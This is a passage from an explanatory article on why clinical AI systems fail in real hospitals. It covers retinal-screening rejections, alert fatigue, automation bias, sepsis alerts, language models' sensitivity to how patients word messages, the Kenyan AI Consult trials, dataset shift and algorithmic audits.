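ARDA rejected 351 more photographs than the ophthalmologists did. Because the programme refers anyone whose photograph ARDA can't grade, this meant about 77 extra referrals per 1,000 people screened. Most of those people probably had no serious eye disease. The rate was more than twice as high in patients over 60. Brant and colleagues suggest cloudy eyes and pupils that don't widen fully as possible reasons. A clinic with mainly elderly patients should therefore expect to refer many more people to a specialist than average.

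The gap between medical assistants and trained photographers is even larger, although the two kinds of clinic also had different patients. Retinopathy serious enough to need attention was almost twice as common in the specialty clinics.

Brant and colleagues explain that the developers chose a strict quality threshold to protect the accuracy of the diagnosis, and that each institution could in principle choose its own. A clinic with a looser threshold would refer fewer people because of bad photographs, but would probably get more wrong grades. A strict threshold does little harm where the room is dark, the photographer is good and a specialist is nearby, so both the model and the clinic contribute to the rejections.

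Several of the researchers work for Google or its sister company Verily. They also left out photographs on which the graders couldn't agree, which were presumably harder for the software too.

### Good alerts ignored, bad advice accepted

Once a system has produced an answer, a person can make two kinds of mistake with it. They can reject a correct output or accept a wrong one:

share of wrong decisions = w × a + (1 − w) × r

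Here, w is the share of outputs that are wrong, a is the share of wrong outputs that staff accept, and r is the share of correct outputs that they reject. The formula assumes that staff who reject an output always decide the opposite.

Suppose two wards use the same model, which is wrong 10% of the time. On the first ward, staff trust the model, accepting 90% of its wrong outputs and rejecting 2% of its correct ones, so 10.8% of decisions are wrong. On the second, staff distrust it, accepting only 20% of its wrong outputs but rejecting 30% of its correct ones, so 29% of decisions are wrong.

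Alert fatigue occurs when staff see so many false or trivial alerts that they start to pay less attention to all of them, including the correct ones. In Michigan, about one in eight hospitalisations flagged by the Epic Sepsis Model involved sepsis, so a nurse would have had good reason to expect the next alert to be false.

A more sensitive system can help fewer patients if it produces so many alerts that staff ignore more of the correct ones. If a system detects 80% of cases but staff act on only half of its correct alerts, 40% of patients with the condition benefit. A higher alert threshold might lower detection to 60%, but if staff then act on 90% of the correct alerts because there are fewer alerts overall, 54% benefit.

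Clinicians sometimes disregard good advice from AI tools. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a Kenyan trial of AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes as they write them and shows a red alert when it detects a serious problem. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918. Clinicians didn't follow the advice at all in 232 cases. Even if those included all 82 alerts with less satisfactory advice, clinicians disregarded good advice at least 150 times.

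Besides fatigue, a clinician might ignore good advice because the patient has already left or can't afford the test. But the experts judged the clinician's response unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases, which must include many where the clinician had followed only part of the advice.

Early versions of AI Consult produced too many alerts. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes one version in which dismissing a red alert made the software check the next part of the note, even if the clinician was still typing it. The unfinished note then set off another alert. Early versions also raised red alerts for gaps in the patient's history that were reasonable to point out but that busy clinicians had no time to fill. The developers fixed the loop and relaxed the threshold for incomplete histories.

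Automation bias is the opposite problem, in which people accept a wrong output because it came from a machine. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a randomised trial to measure this bias with ChatGPT-4o. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the participants were physicians in Pakistan who had training in AI and could choose whether to consult the model. One group got error-free advice, while the other group's included wrong recommendations.

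Handler (2026), in *Clinical AI Has Boomed*, a summary of a report by Stanford and Harvard researchers, cites the trial as evidence that clinicians follow wrong recommendations even when they could have detected the errors. She adds that their decisions were worse than if they had not used AI. Both groups in the trial had AI advice, so it can show the harm of bad advice compared with good advice, but not compared with no AI. A model that is usually right could still improve decisions overall while causing some mistakes that the doctor would never have made alone.

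Such trials are still needed with newer models, because better models will make fewer mistakes and physicians who rarely see a mistake may stop looking for one. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers planted serious errors in the advice for three cases, which tested how carefully the physicians checked it.

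Scepticism lowers the share of wrong outputs that staff accept but is likely to raise the share of correct ones they reject, so hospitals can't fix both problems just by telling staff to be more or less sceptical. In the Kenyan trial, experts judged only 42 of the 1,000 red alerts to be at all unsafe or inappropriate, so ignoring alerts was probably the more common mistake there. With a less accurate system, accepting wrong outputs could easily be more common.

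### A sepsis alert for children

A hospital can also adapt how its staff work to fit a model. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) describes how two emergency departments in a children's health system did this with a sepsis model they had bought. When a child's score crossed the threshold, an alert interrupted the nurse, and the clinicians then called a sepsis huddle, a brief meeting to decide what to do.

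The model performed substantially worse than the vendor had reported. Some of the drop is probably because the researchers' definitions took into account the threshold and the timing of alerts in practice. Late alerts can make a model look better than it is, as they did in Michigan.

Sepsis was also rare, occurring in 1,114 of 331,061 visits after the alert went live. If the system had raised a false alarm in just 1% of the other visits, there would have been about 3,300 false alarms, and at most a quarter of its alerts would have been correct.

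Some care still improved. Children with sepsis got their first fluids an average of 16.7 minutes sooner than before the alert was introduced (margin of error 1.5 to 31.8 minutes). They got their first antibiotics after 102 minutes instead of 112, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

After the alert went live, the share of children with sepsis who died within 30 days fell from 6.1% (45 of 741) to 4.7% (52 of 1,114). The drop wasn't statistically significant, and as in the before-and-after study of Epic's alerts, the death rate may have fallen only because doctors were diagnosing milder cases. Recorded sepsis became about 22% more common, but deaths among children with sepsis barely changed as a share of all visits, from 16.8 to 15.7 per 100,000.

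The study compared two periods, so other changes between January 2021 and April 2024 could also have affected the results. The huddles could still plausibly have helped, because a prompt to gather round a sick child and decide on treatment could speed up care even if the model behind it is mediocre. If so, the benefit came from the model and the huddles together, and another hospital that installs the model without the huddles shouldn't expect the same benefit.

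### When the patient's wording is part of the input

Two patients with the same illness can describe it to a language model differently. The medical advice should not change because one writes a calm paragraph and the other types in capitals, misspells the name of a drug and exaggerates.

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested whether altering a patient's message changes a model's advice. They used GPT-4, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 (70 billion and 8 billion parameters) and Palmyra-Med, which is specialised in medicine. They took 61 messages from artificial cancer patients and 147 health questions from Reddit, leaving out cases where the patient's sex mattered medically. They altered each message in nine ways and compared the models' answers on whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should see a clinician, and whether they needed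 a test or other resource.

Language models can answer the same message differently each time, so the team measured how often the models changed their answers when given the original message again, and subtracted that from how often they changed them when the message was altered. The table shows the results for advice about managing at home, in percentage points above this baseline, averaged over the four models.

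| Alteration | Advice changed | Patient wrongly told to manage at home |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful, dramatic language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Patient's gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |

Dramatic language had the largest effect, but extra spaces and capital letters give clearer evidence that the failure comes from the model. They can't change the symptoms, yet they still altered the advice in 5% to 6% of cases beyond the baseline. Llama 3 wrote the dramatic versions and could have slightly changed the symptoms in the process, although the team checked the results by hand.

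Overall accuracy on these messages didn't change, so the alterations must have corrected some answers while spoiling others. A hospital that tracked only accuracy would have seen nothing wrong. But telling a sick person to stay at home is more dangerous than sending a healthy person to a clinic, because the sick person can miss treatment they need. Women were also more likely than men to be wrongly told to manage at home, for example after the team inserted extra spaces.

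The team then gave the models 1,333 cases to diagnose, mostly based on medical exam questions, with AI programs playing the patients. This time accuracy fell by about 7 points on average. Gourabathina and colleagues say that conversation amplifies the problem, but their figures don't clearly support this. Accuracy fell by 7.6 points in conversations with several turns and by 7.5 points when the models got the whole case at once. The type of task may matter more than whether it involves a conversation.

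Caution is also warranted because the smaller Llama 3 model, one of the four tested, sorted the answers into categories, and clinicians had supplied correct answers for only some of the messages. The models are also several generations old, so the size of the effect may be quite different in current ones. The team doesn't claim that a given alteration will always push advice in the same direction.

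If current models still have this weakness, it will affect some hospitals more than others. A hospital whose patients write mostly in a second language, or whose messaging software inserts stray line breaks, could have a higher error rate than a hospital with the same model and equally sick patients.

Many tests would miss such problems because they don't use real messages. Handler cites a review of more than 500 studies, of which nearly half used questions like those in medical exams and only 5% used data from real patients. In another study she describes, researchers replaced the correct answer in multiple-choice questions with "none of the other answers". The questions required the same reasoning, but the accuracy of leading models fell, in some cases by more than a third. Models also did worse when they had to ask follow-up questions or cope with incomplete information.

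Missing information matters most when patients use a chatbot on their own. An exam question includes the facts an expert considers relevant, but a patient has to guess which facts matter and might describe a headache at length without mentioning that it began after a fall. The chatbot could give a reasonable answer to what the patient wrote and still miss a bleed in the brain. Part of the failure lies with the model if it should have asked about a fall, and part lies in the exchange, since a doctor's summary of the same patient would have got a better answer.

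Nobody with medical training is there to notice the mistake either. Handler warns that patients may trust a confident-sounding chatbot too much, and that few studies test whether such tools reduce missed diagnoses or improve health.

### Two tests of the same tool in Kenya

The best evidence on language models in routine care comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi that uses a language model tool called AI Consult. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. AI Consult reads clinicians' notes in the background and shows a green tick, a yellow bell that they can open or ignore, or a red alert that they must acknowledge.

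Korom and colleagues studied about 40,000 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly chose half of its clinicians to use the tool, which ran silently for the rest. Physicians who didn't know which group a visit came from rated the notes from 5,666 visits. In the first month, clinicians had some training but little further encouragement. From March, Penda added coaching by colleagues, recognition for those who used the tool well, and feedback on how often each clinician left a red alert unresolved.

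| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction from March |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

From March, about 50% of visits had a treatment error with the tool, compared with 57% without it. These rates are high partly because the raters counted any clinically meaningful shortcoming in the treatment plan as an error. The first month's reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance.

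Clinicians also began to act on more alerts. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. That share later fell to 20% among clinicians who could see them and stayed at 40% among those who could not. The model was GPT-4o throughout, so the improvement came from how the clinics used it.

Coaching may not explain all of the improvement. During the first month, Penda's staff found that the tool had slowed down because so many clinicians were using it at once, and engineers rewrote it to respond in under three seconds on average. They also stopped it from asking for tests that the clinics didn't have. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had left to collect medicine, so the advice came too late, and Penda taught them to write during the visit. Any of these changes could have made the tool more useful. The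 margins of error for the two periods also overlap, and the effect on choosing tests was no larger after March.

OpenAI paid for the study, helped to analyse it and selected the physicians who rated the notes. Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Because the ratings were based on notes, a tool that prompts clinicians to write better notes can also make care look better than it was.

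The trial by Agweyu and colleagues followed the patients themselves. From April to July 2025, it randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda to work with or without the tool, with no added incentives to use it. Notes were again better with the tool, and experts were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate. But treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of the 4,693 patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the 4,654 in the other group.

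In the raw figures, failure was slightly less common without the tool. But some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than to the other, and after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The margin of error runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial can't distinguish a modest benefit from none. A large benefit is unlikely, at least over two weeks in a network that already checked the quality of its care.

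The earlier study gives only weak evidence that the tool would have helped patients more if the trial had included Penda's coaching. When Penda phoned its patients after eight days, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference wasn't statistically significant, and about six in ten patients didn't respond.

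## Why does anticipating errors take knowledge of the site?

A hospital has only unlabelled data, the model's inputs without the correct answers, until it learns its patients' outcomes. This took 3 to 14 days for Kopanitsa's sepsis system. Unlabelled data can show that something has changed, but often not what changed or whether the predictions are still right. Someone who works at the hospital may already know what changed, because they ordered a new machine or rewrote the rule for requesting a test.

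### What data without outcomes can't show

Suppose a model flags patients who probably have a certain disease. At the hospital that supplied its training data, it flagged 400 of 2,000 patients. Of those, 320 had the disease, as did 80 of the 1,600 it didn't flag. At a new hospital it flags 700 of 2,000 patients, and nobody knows yet which of them have the disease. At least three explanations fit the increase in flags.

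| | Flagged | Ill | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original hospital | 400 | 400 | 80 | 80 |
| New hospital, if more patients have worrying signs that carry the same risk as before (covariate shift) | 700 | 625 | 65 | 140 |
| New hospital, if the disease is twice as common and has the same signs (prevalence shift) | 700 | 800 | 160 | 60 |
| New hospital, if the disease is no more common but a change in measurement makes more people look ill | 700 | 400 | 40 | 340 |

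The hospital counts 700 flagged patients in every case, but the model could have missed between 40 and 160 patients. If the hospital monitored the model for another year, it would only get a more precise estimate of the share of patients flagged.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even someone who knows every input and outcome at the old site and every input at the new one can't work out how often an arbitrary model will be wrong at the new site without assuming something about the shift. The assumption has to determine P(Y|X), the risk that each set of inputs carries at the new site. Assuming covariate shift keeps the old risks, while assuming prevalence shift adjusts them using Bayes' rule. In the example, the two assumptions give 205 and 220 errors, and no one can tell from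 the inputs which is correct.

More data doesn't help if none of the data from the new site is labelled. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes this point about unlabelled samples of any size. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives an example with two inputs, where no amount of labelled data from the old site and unlabelled data from the new one can show which input a model should use. The metal letter on chest X-rays poses a similar problem. Suppose the letter and the lung shadow always appeared together at the old hospital, but many X-rays at the new one have only the letter. Someone then has to check whether those patients have pneumonia, or know why staff use the letter.

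Garg and colleagues still offer a practical way to estimate a model's error rate without outcomes, using the model's confidence score for each answer. Suppose the model was wrong in 10% of cases at the old site, and 10% of its answers there had a confidence below 70%. If 18% of its answers at the new site fall below 70%, the method predicts an error rate of 18%. On standard collections of images and text, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But it works only if the model's confidence falls along with its accuracy. A model that has learned a shortcut can give wrong answers with high confidence, and the estimate would then be too low.

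Software can sometimes identify the kind of shift. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) describes a program that compares the images and the model's outputs with the originals. With test sets of 250 to 500 cases, the program correctly identified acquisition shifts 89% of the time on average. When prevalence had also changed, it identified the combination in 77% to 100% of tests, depending on the dataset.

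This doesn't contradict the proof, because the program chooses among kinds of shift that its developers expected. If the new hospital differed only in how its doctors defined pneumonia, the images and the model's outputs would be the same as before, and no program that used just those could detect the difference.

### One rise in lactate, three remedies

Even an obvious shift in a model's input data can have several causes. Suppose a hospital's sepsis model uses lactate levels, and the mean level among tested patients rises from 1.8 to 2.3 mmol/L within a month.

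| Cause | Effect on the model | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Patients are sicker | More alerts, most of them justified if the model learned the risk at high lactate correctly | Prepare staff for more alerts. If the model saw few very ill patients in training, retrain it with more weight on them |
| A new analyser reads 0.5 mmol/L too high | Predicted risks too high for everyone tested | Correct the analyser, or subtract 0.5 before the result reaches the model |
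| Doctors now test only patients they suspect of having sepsis | The same result now comes with a doctor's suspicion, and many patients have no result | Retrain on records from after the change, or give the model the reason for the test |

The last cause can raise the mean lactate even if no patient's lactate changes. Suppose doctors suspect sepsis in half of all patients, and the mean is 2.3 in that half and 1.3 in the other. Testing everyone gives a mean of 1.8. If the hospital stops testing patients without suspected sepsis, the mean among tested patients rises to 2.3.

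The wrong remedy can do harm. If the hospital subtracts 0.5 from every result when patients really are sicker, the model will underestimate their risk.

The individual results offer some clues, because a faulty analyser raises even the lowest values by 0.5, while sicker patients mainly add high values and selective testing reduces the number of tests. But if a hospital replaces its analyser in the same month that flu season starts, these patterns overlap. The laboratory could settle the question in an afternoon by running the same blood samples on both machines, provided that someone tells the people responsible for the model about the new machine.

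### Why reweighting doesn't fix the analyser

Importance weighting, the remedy that failed in the example of two hospitals with different monitors, gives each training case a weight according to how much more common such cases are at the new site:

weight = share of patients with these inputs at the new site / share at the old site

If 5% of patients at the old site and 10% at the new one have a lactate above 4, each training patient in that group gets a weight of 2. The others get a weight of 0.90 / 0.95, or about 0.95. Developers can use the weights to retrain the model or to estimate its error rate at the new site. Garg and colleagues explain that this weighting is valid if patients with the same inputs have the same risk at both sites, and if every kind of patient at the new site also appears in the old data.

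A faulty analyser breaks the first condition. Suppose the odds of sepsis double with each extra 0.5 mmol/L of lactate, and a patient whose true lactate is 1.8 has a 10% risk. The new analyser reports 2.3, so the model gives her an 18% risk. Importance weighting gives more weight to earlier patients with a reading of 2.3, because that reading is now more common. But those patients really had a lactate of 2.3 and an 18% risk, so the retrained model will still learn that 2.3 means 18%, however much weight they get. Subtracting 0.5 from her reading gives the correct 10%.

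### Drawing a map of the causes

Butler and colleagues argue that developers should work out how a hospital produces its data before they choose a correction. They sort the sources of dataset shift into three broad groups:

- Population shifts change who the patients are, for instance their age, their other illnesses or how easily they can get to a hospital.
- Observation shifts change how staff select, treat, measure and record patients. One clinic weighs its patients while another asks them what they weigh, and two doctors can give the same patient different scores on a scale of consciousness.
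- Definition shifts change what an entry means. Covid-19 had no diagnosis code of its own until April 2020, so earlier cases went into the records as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome.

An earlier list in *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) includes annotation shift, which occurs when the experts who label the images follow different policies or have different experience. Correcting it may require the experts to relabel part of the data.

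Shifts in the same group can need different remedies. The faulty analyser and the new testing rule are both observation shifts, but the first needs a subtraction and the second needs retraining. Butler and colleagues therefore also draw a causal graph, in which circles stand for variables, arrows between them for direct causes, and a square for the site. An arrow from the square to a circle means that the variable may behave differently at another site. Leaving out the arrow means claiming that the variable behaves the same way at both sites.

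For lactate, the main chain is:

illness → true lactate → recorded lactate

In the graph, the arrow from the site points to illness if the new hospital's patients are sicker, and to recorded lactate if its analyser is different. If the hospital has a different rule for when to test, the graph needs another circle for the decision to test. Drawing the graph forces a team to ask about each of these differences before the model arrives.

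In one of Butler and colleagues' examples, a model predicts whether a patient will have severe dementia within two years. It uses a biological marker of Alzheimer's disease and whether the patient takes donepezil, a drug that treats the symptoms. Some clinics prescribe donepezil only when symptoms are advanced, so a model trained there learns that a prescription means severe dementia is close. At a clinic that prescribes it at the first signs, the same model would overestimate the risk. The graph has an arrow from the site to the prescription but none to the marker, so Butler and colleagues recommend leaving the prescription out. This makes the model somewhat less accurate at the original clinic, and they accept that a team might keep the prescription if the expected loss elsewhere is small.

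In another example, a model predicts readmission for heart failure, and severe asthma is one of its inputs. An admission policy can bias the model, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that of 1,000 people, 100 have severe heart failure and 100 have severe asthma, and that the two conditions are unrelated, so ten people have both. A specialised hospital admits only people with at least one of them.

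| | Share with severe heart failure, all 1,000 people | Share with severe heart failure, admitted patients only |
|---|---|---|
| People with severe asthma | 10 of 100 (10%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| People without it | 90 of 900 (10%) | 90 of 90 (100%) |

In the hospital's records, asthma appears to protect against severe heart failure, because patients without asthma were admitted only if they had it. At a community hospital that admits patients more freely, this pattern is weaker or absent. With these numbers, the model's risk estimates there would still be right for patients with asthma but too high for patients without asthma.

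The pneumonia program that treated asthma as a good sign learned a similar pattern, but intensive care caused that one. To correct for the admission problem, Butler and colleagues weight each patient by 1 divided by the chance that the hospital would admit someone with those conditions. This weighting requires data on people whom the hospital turned away. Weighting would be impossible in the extreme example above, since people with neither condition have no chance of admission. A team would then have to rely on medical knowledge that the two diseases are unrelated.

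### When the map is wrong

The accuracy of a causal graph depends on the knowledge used to draw it. In the dementia example, leaving out an arrow from the site to the biological marker assumes that the site doesn't directly affect the marker's measured value. If the new clinic's laboratory used a different test, the marker would cause the model to fail, even though the team had kept it as an input because it seemed safe.

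Butler and colleagues acknowledge that causal graphs of real systems are often wrong or incomplete, and that some shifts have unknown or undocumented origins. They also say that professional habits and hospital policies may be hard to draw as a graph. They worked through three case studies on paper but didn't test whether teams that draw such graphs foresee more failures than teams that don't.

Staff can be unaware of differences in their own hospital. Researchers at Mount Sinai didn't know that the emergency department stored its X-rays with black and white reversed until they looked at the images. A nurse may not know that the vendor updated a patient monitor's software overnight, and the engineer who installed the update may not know that a model uses its readings.

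So it seems best to use the graph to make predictions that people can check. If the analyser is at fault, the new machine should give a higher reading than the old one for the same blood. If patients are sicker, more of them should need intensive care. Knowledge of the site narrows the possible explanations to a few, and people can then use a small amount of well-chosen data to decide between them.

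### An audit of a hip-fracture detector

In *The medical algorithmic audit*, Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) adapt a general AI audit into a procedure for finding a system's weaknesses before they harm patients. They argue that the audit requires clinical and technical expertise as well as knowledge of the site where staff will use the system. In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) tried the procedure on a program for detecting hip fractures on X-rays.

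The program seemed excellent. Its developers had trained it on 45,786 hip images from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. On 400 other images from the same hospital, half of which showed a fracture, its AUROC was 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists. This comparison somewhat understated the radiologists' performance because it counted only their "definitely fracture" answers as positive. When the team also counted less certain fracture answers, the radiologists' AUROC rose to 0.985. The program missed nine of the 200 fractures and raised one false alarm.

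The audit has five steps.

In the scoping stage, the auditors write down what the system is for and what benefits it should bring. The hip program looks for fractures in emergency patients, and a positive result leads to admission under the orthopaedic team. The intended benefits include faster surgery and fewer unnecessary scans. Another hospital might want something different from the same program, and different errors would then matter most.

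In mapping, the auditors trace the path of the data through the software and of the patient through the hospital. At each point they list what could go wrong, a method engineers call failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). They then rate each possible failure. The hip audit scored severity from 1 to 4, where 4 could mean injury or death, and frequency from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day). An FMEA usually also scores how likely staff are to notice a failure in time, but the hip audit left this out because staff would have struggled to notice most of the failures.

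**Collecting evidence.** The auditors gather the results of earlier tests, a description of the training data and a diagram of how data reaches the model. They also need a way to run their own cases through the model. Liu and colleagues consider access to the training data itself a low priority, because a model can make almost no errors on its training cases and still fail in use. A description of the data can be enough to reveal a gap. For example, the hip program's developers removed 18,981 of 69,344 images (27%) because they showed metal implants, so a hospital would need another plan for patients with implants.

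To test a system, the auditors compare results across groups of patients, examine individual errors and, where possible, deliberately alter inputs, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped markers between X-rays. For the hip program, the planned comparisons by age, sex and type of fracture showed nothing alarming. Then a radiologist reviewed the errors one by one and noticed that several involved abnormal bones.

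The team searched the 400 images for more such cases and found six, all showing Paget's disease (which distorts bone) or a badly deformed hip joint. The program was wrong on three of the six, compared with 2.5% of all images. The true error rate for such patients could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%, and the team identified the group only after seeing the errors, so the finding needs confirmation. The finding is still specific enough for a hospital to act on. If one in ten patients at a hospital had these bone abnormalities, and the error rates for patients with and without them stayed the same, the program would be wrong on about 6.6% of images there.

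One of the missed fractures was so badly displaced that a radiologist would consider it easy to spot. Readers couldn't have seen this miss in the summary scores, because the program's AUROC was 1.000 for both moderately and severely displaced fractures. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that the program relies on a curve along the inner edge of the bone, and that the displaced pieces happened to form a similar curve. They caution that one error can't prove this explanation.

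During **reflection**, the auditors decide what to do about each risk. Developers can retrain the model, move its alert threshold or narrow its intended use. Hospitals usually can't change the model, but they can have a person check certain cases, standardise how staff place markers, use a different care pathway for some patients or stop using the system. Liu and colleagues also suggest agreeing in advance on a minimum performance and stopping use at once if the system falls below it. For the hip program, they recommend monitoring its results on deformed hips and excluding such patients if the results confirm the weakness. Excluding them would work only if the person taking the X-ray could recognise a deformed hip before the program analyses the image.

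The most serious problem appeared when the team tested the program on 81 images from Stanford in California. Its AUROC was still 0.980, but at the threshold chosen in Adelaide it missed ten of 40 fractures, and its sensitivity fell from 95.5% to 75.0%. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues consider that too low for the program to be usable there. Lowering the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001 raised the sensitivity to about 97%, but the program then gave false alarms for about 12% of the hips without a fracture.

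They don't identify why the scores were so much lower at Stanford. Even a careful review of errors from Adelaide could not have measured that drop. An auditor who knew that Stanford's images came from different equipment might have predicted that the threshold would need checking, but only a test on local images could show where to set it.

### Do such audits predict later failures?

No published study appears to have audited a clinical AI system, followed it in use and counted how many of its failures the audit had predicted. *The Medical Algorithmic Audit* (Kale, Liu and Denniston, 2022) describes a plan to try its audit on a skin-cancer system already in use at University Hospitals Birmingham, including interviews with the people involved. The paper reports no results, and none seem to have appeared since.

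The closest evidence comes from studies of FMEA in other parts of medicine. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) asked two teams at English teaching hospitals to list what could go wrong with two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin, then compared the lists with 22 incidents that staff had reported over three years. Thirteen (59%) were of a type the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were missed doses, the most commonly reported problem, which neither team had listed.

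*Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) reports similar results for lung radiotherapy at a British cancer centre. Seven people spent about 30 hours in total and listed 36 possible failures, which covered 25 of 38 reported incidents. Most of the 13 they missed were delays or appointment problems. One was a software fault that the manufacturer considered unpredictable. Gilmore and Rowbottom cite another radiotherapy study by Yang and colleagues in which the analysis covered 20 of 33 incidents. Across the three studies, the analyses covered 58 of 93 incidents, or 62%.

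That figure may make prediction look easier than it is. The antibiotic incidents had happened in the teams' own hospitals before the teams met, and failures of a new technology should be harder to predict. On the other hand, the incidents that the radiotherapy teams missed were mostly minor. Incident reports are also an incomplete record of what goes wrong. At the cancer centre, all 38 came from physicists and radiographers, and none from a doctor.

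The two teams in the antibiotic study and the team at the cancer centre tended to think of what people might do wrong and overlook what they might fail to do. An audit of clinical AI could easily have the same gap. A team might spend hours considering wrong diagnoses and never ask what happens if a laboratory result arrives late or a patient's photograph never reaches the software.

The ratings seem less reliable than the lists. In the antibiotic study, how often the teams expected a failure had little relation to how often staff reported it. The usual method of multiplying the scores is also mathematically flawed, because a severity of 8 isn't twice as bad as a severity of 4 in any measurable sense. At the cancer centre, multiplication ranked treating the wrong patient 31st out of 36 risks, because that error was rare and easy to notice. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the product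 as a measure of safety, but a hospital that uses it only to set priorities could still neglect its worst risks.

Regular updates can fill some of the gaps. In *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops*, a team linked its list of possible failures to its incident reports and added 16 new failures in just over 15 months. A radiology group described in *State of the AI* combines hazard analysis with monitoring so that it can check its estimates of how likely each hazard is. An audit is therefore mainly useful as a first list, which a hospital should expect to be incomplete.

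### What to find out about a site

No one person knows everything that matters about a hospital, so a team should ask people in several professions. It should also ask when each fact last changed and when it will next change, because a correct answer can be out of date within a month. The table lists facts to collect, the people likely to know them, and the failures those facts help predict.

| Fact about the site | Who is likely to know | Failure it helps to predict |
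|---|---|---|
| Patients' ages, how ill they are and who refers them | Department heads, admissions staff | Poor predictions for patients the model rarely saw in training, such as those with early disease |
| How common the condition is | Local specialists | More false alarms for each correct alert, and predicted risks that are too high or too low |
| How many patients have implants, deformities or other features missing from the training data | Radiographers, surgeons | No answer, or a high error rate in that group |
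| The make, settings and software version of each scanner and analyser | Radiographers, laboratory managers, engineers | Images the model can't interpret, or scores that no longer suit the alert threshold |
| Where staff use markers, ink, drains and bedside machines | Radiographers, ward nurses | Missed cases and false alarms caused by shortcuts |
| Which patients get each test, and what the order sets contain | Doctors, nurses | Wrong risks for tested and untested patients |
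| How long results and notes take to reach the record | Laboratory staff, ward nurses | Warnings that come too late |
| Whether staff measure weight and symptoms or ask the patient | Nurses, clinic assistants | Different predictions for the same patient |
| When doctors admit, treat or prescribe | Senior doctors, pharmacists | Low predicted risks for patients whom good care had protected, or high ones for patients treated early |
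| How the hospital defines and codes the outcome | Coding staff, quality managers | Poor calibration, or a local test that makes the model look better or worse than it is |
| Which languages patients write in, and how their messages reach the model | Receptionists, interpreters, software staff | Advice that changes with the wording |
| Room lighting, internet speed and the training of whoever takes the images | Clinic nurses, photographers | Rejected photographs and patients who never get a diagnosis |
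| Who answers alerts, and how many they can handle in a shift | Ward nurses, rapid response teams | Correct alerts that staff ignore |

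## Do better models, local testing or monitoring prevent the errors?

Better models, local testing and monitoring each prevent some errors, but none is reliable on its own. Special training methods haven't consistently beaten ordinary training on patient records. A local test can reveal a serious failure before it harms anyone, but measuring a small one takes thousands of patients if the disease is rare. Monitoring software often detects a change quickly, but someone still has to check whether the model is making more mistakes.

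### Training a model to work everywhere

A model that worked at every hospital would be the best solution, because a small clinic could use it without a statistician or months of local data. Ordinary training instead pools all the patients and minimizes the average error, so the model will use any pattern that helps on average.

Researchers have developed alternatives that use the hospital or period each patient came from. Invariant risk minimisation penalises a model for relying on patterns whose link to the disease varies between hospitals or periods. If a lung shadow multiplies the odds of pneumonia by five at every hospital, while a metal letter multiplies them by ten at one hospital and by two at another, the model should learn to rely more on the shadow. Distribution matching adjusts a model until its internal representations of patients from different hospitals or periods are similar.

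*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2022) tested five such methods on intensive-care records from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The researchers trained models on patients from 2008 to 2016 to predict death, sepsis, a long stay or the need for a ventilator, then tested them on patients from 2017 to 2019. Some methods could also use up to 1,500 records from the later period, without the outcomes.

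The special methods did about as well as ordinary training on the same years. There were significant differences in both directions, but Guo and colleagues describe them all as small. The usual procedure for choosing a method's settings tended to pick settings so weak that they barely affected training, and stronger settings didn't help.

The paper's summary gives the differences in AUROC as −0.003 to 0.050 but doesn't specify whether a positive number means ordinary training or a special method did better. Ordinary training on six more years of data raised the AUROC by at most 0.049, so a gain of 0.050 from a special method would have been a success. The paper's conclusion therefore makes sense only if positive numbers mean ordinary training did better.

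Training on more recent data helped more. Models trained on patients from 2017 to 2019 beat those trained on earlier years by up to 0.071. A hospital can't train on future patients, but this suggests that updating its model would help more than using a more sophisticated training method. The study covered one hospital over time, so it doesn't show how well the methods would work when a model is moved to another hospital.

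### Why ordinary training is hard to beat

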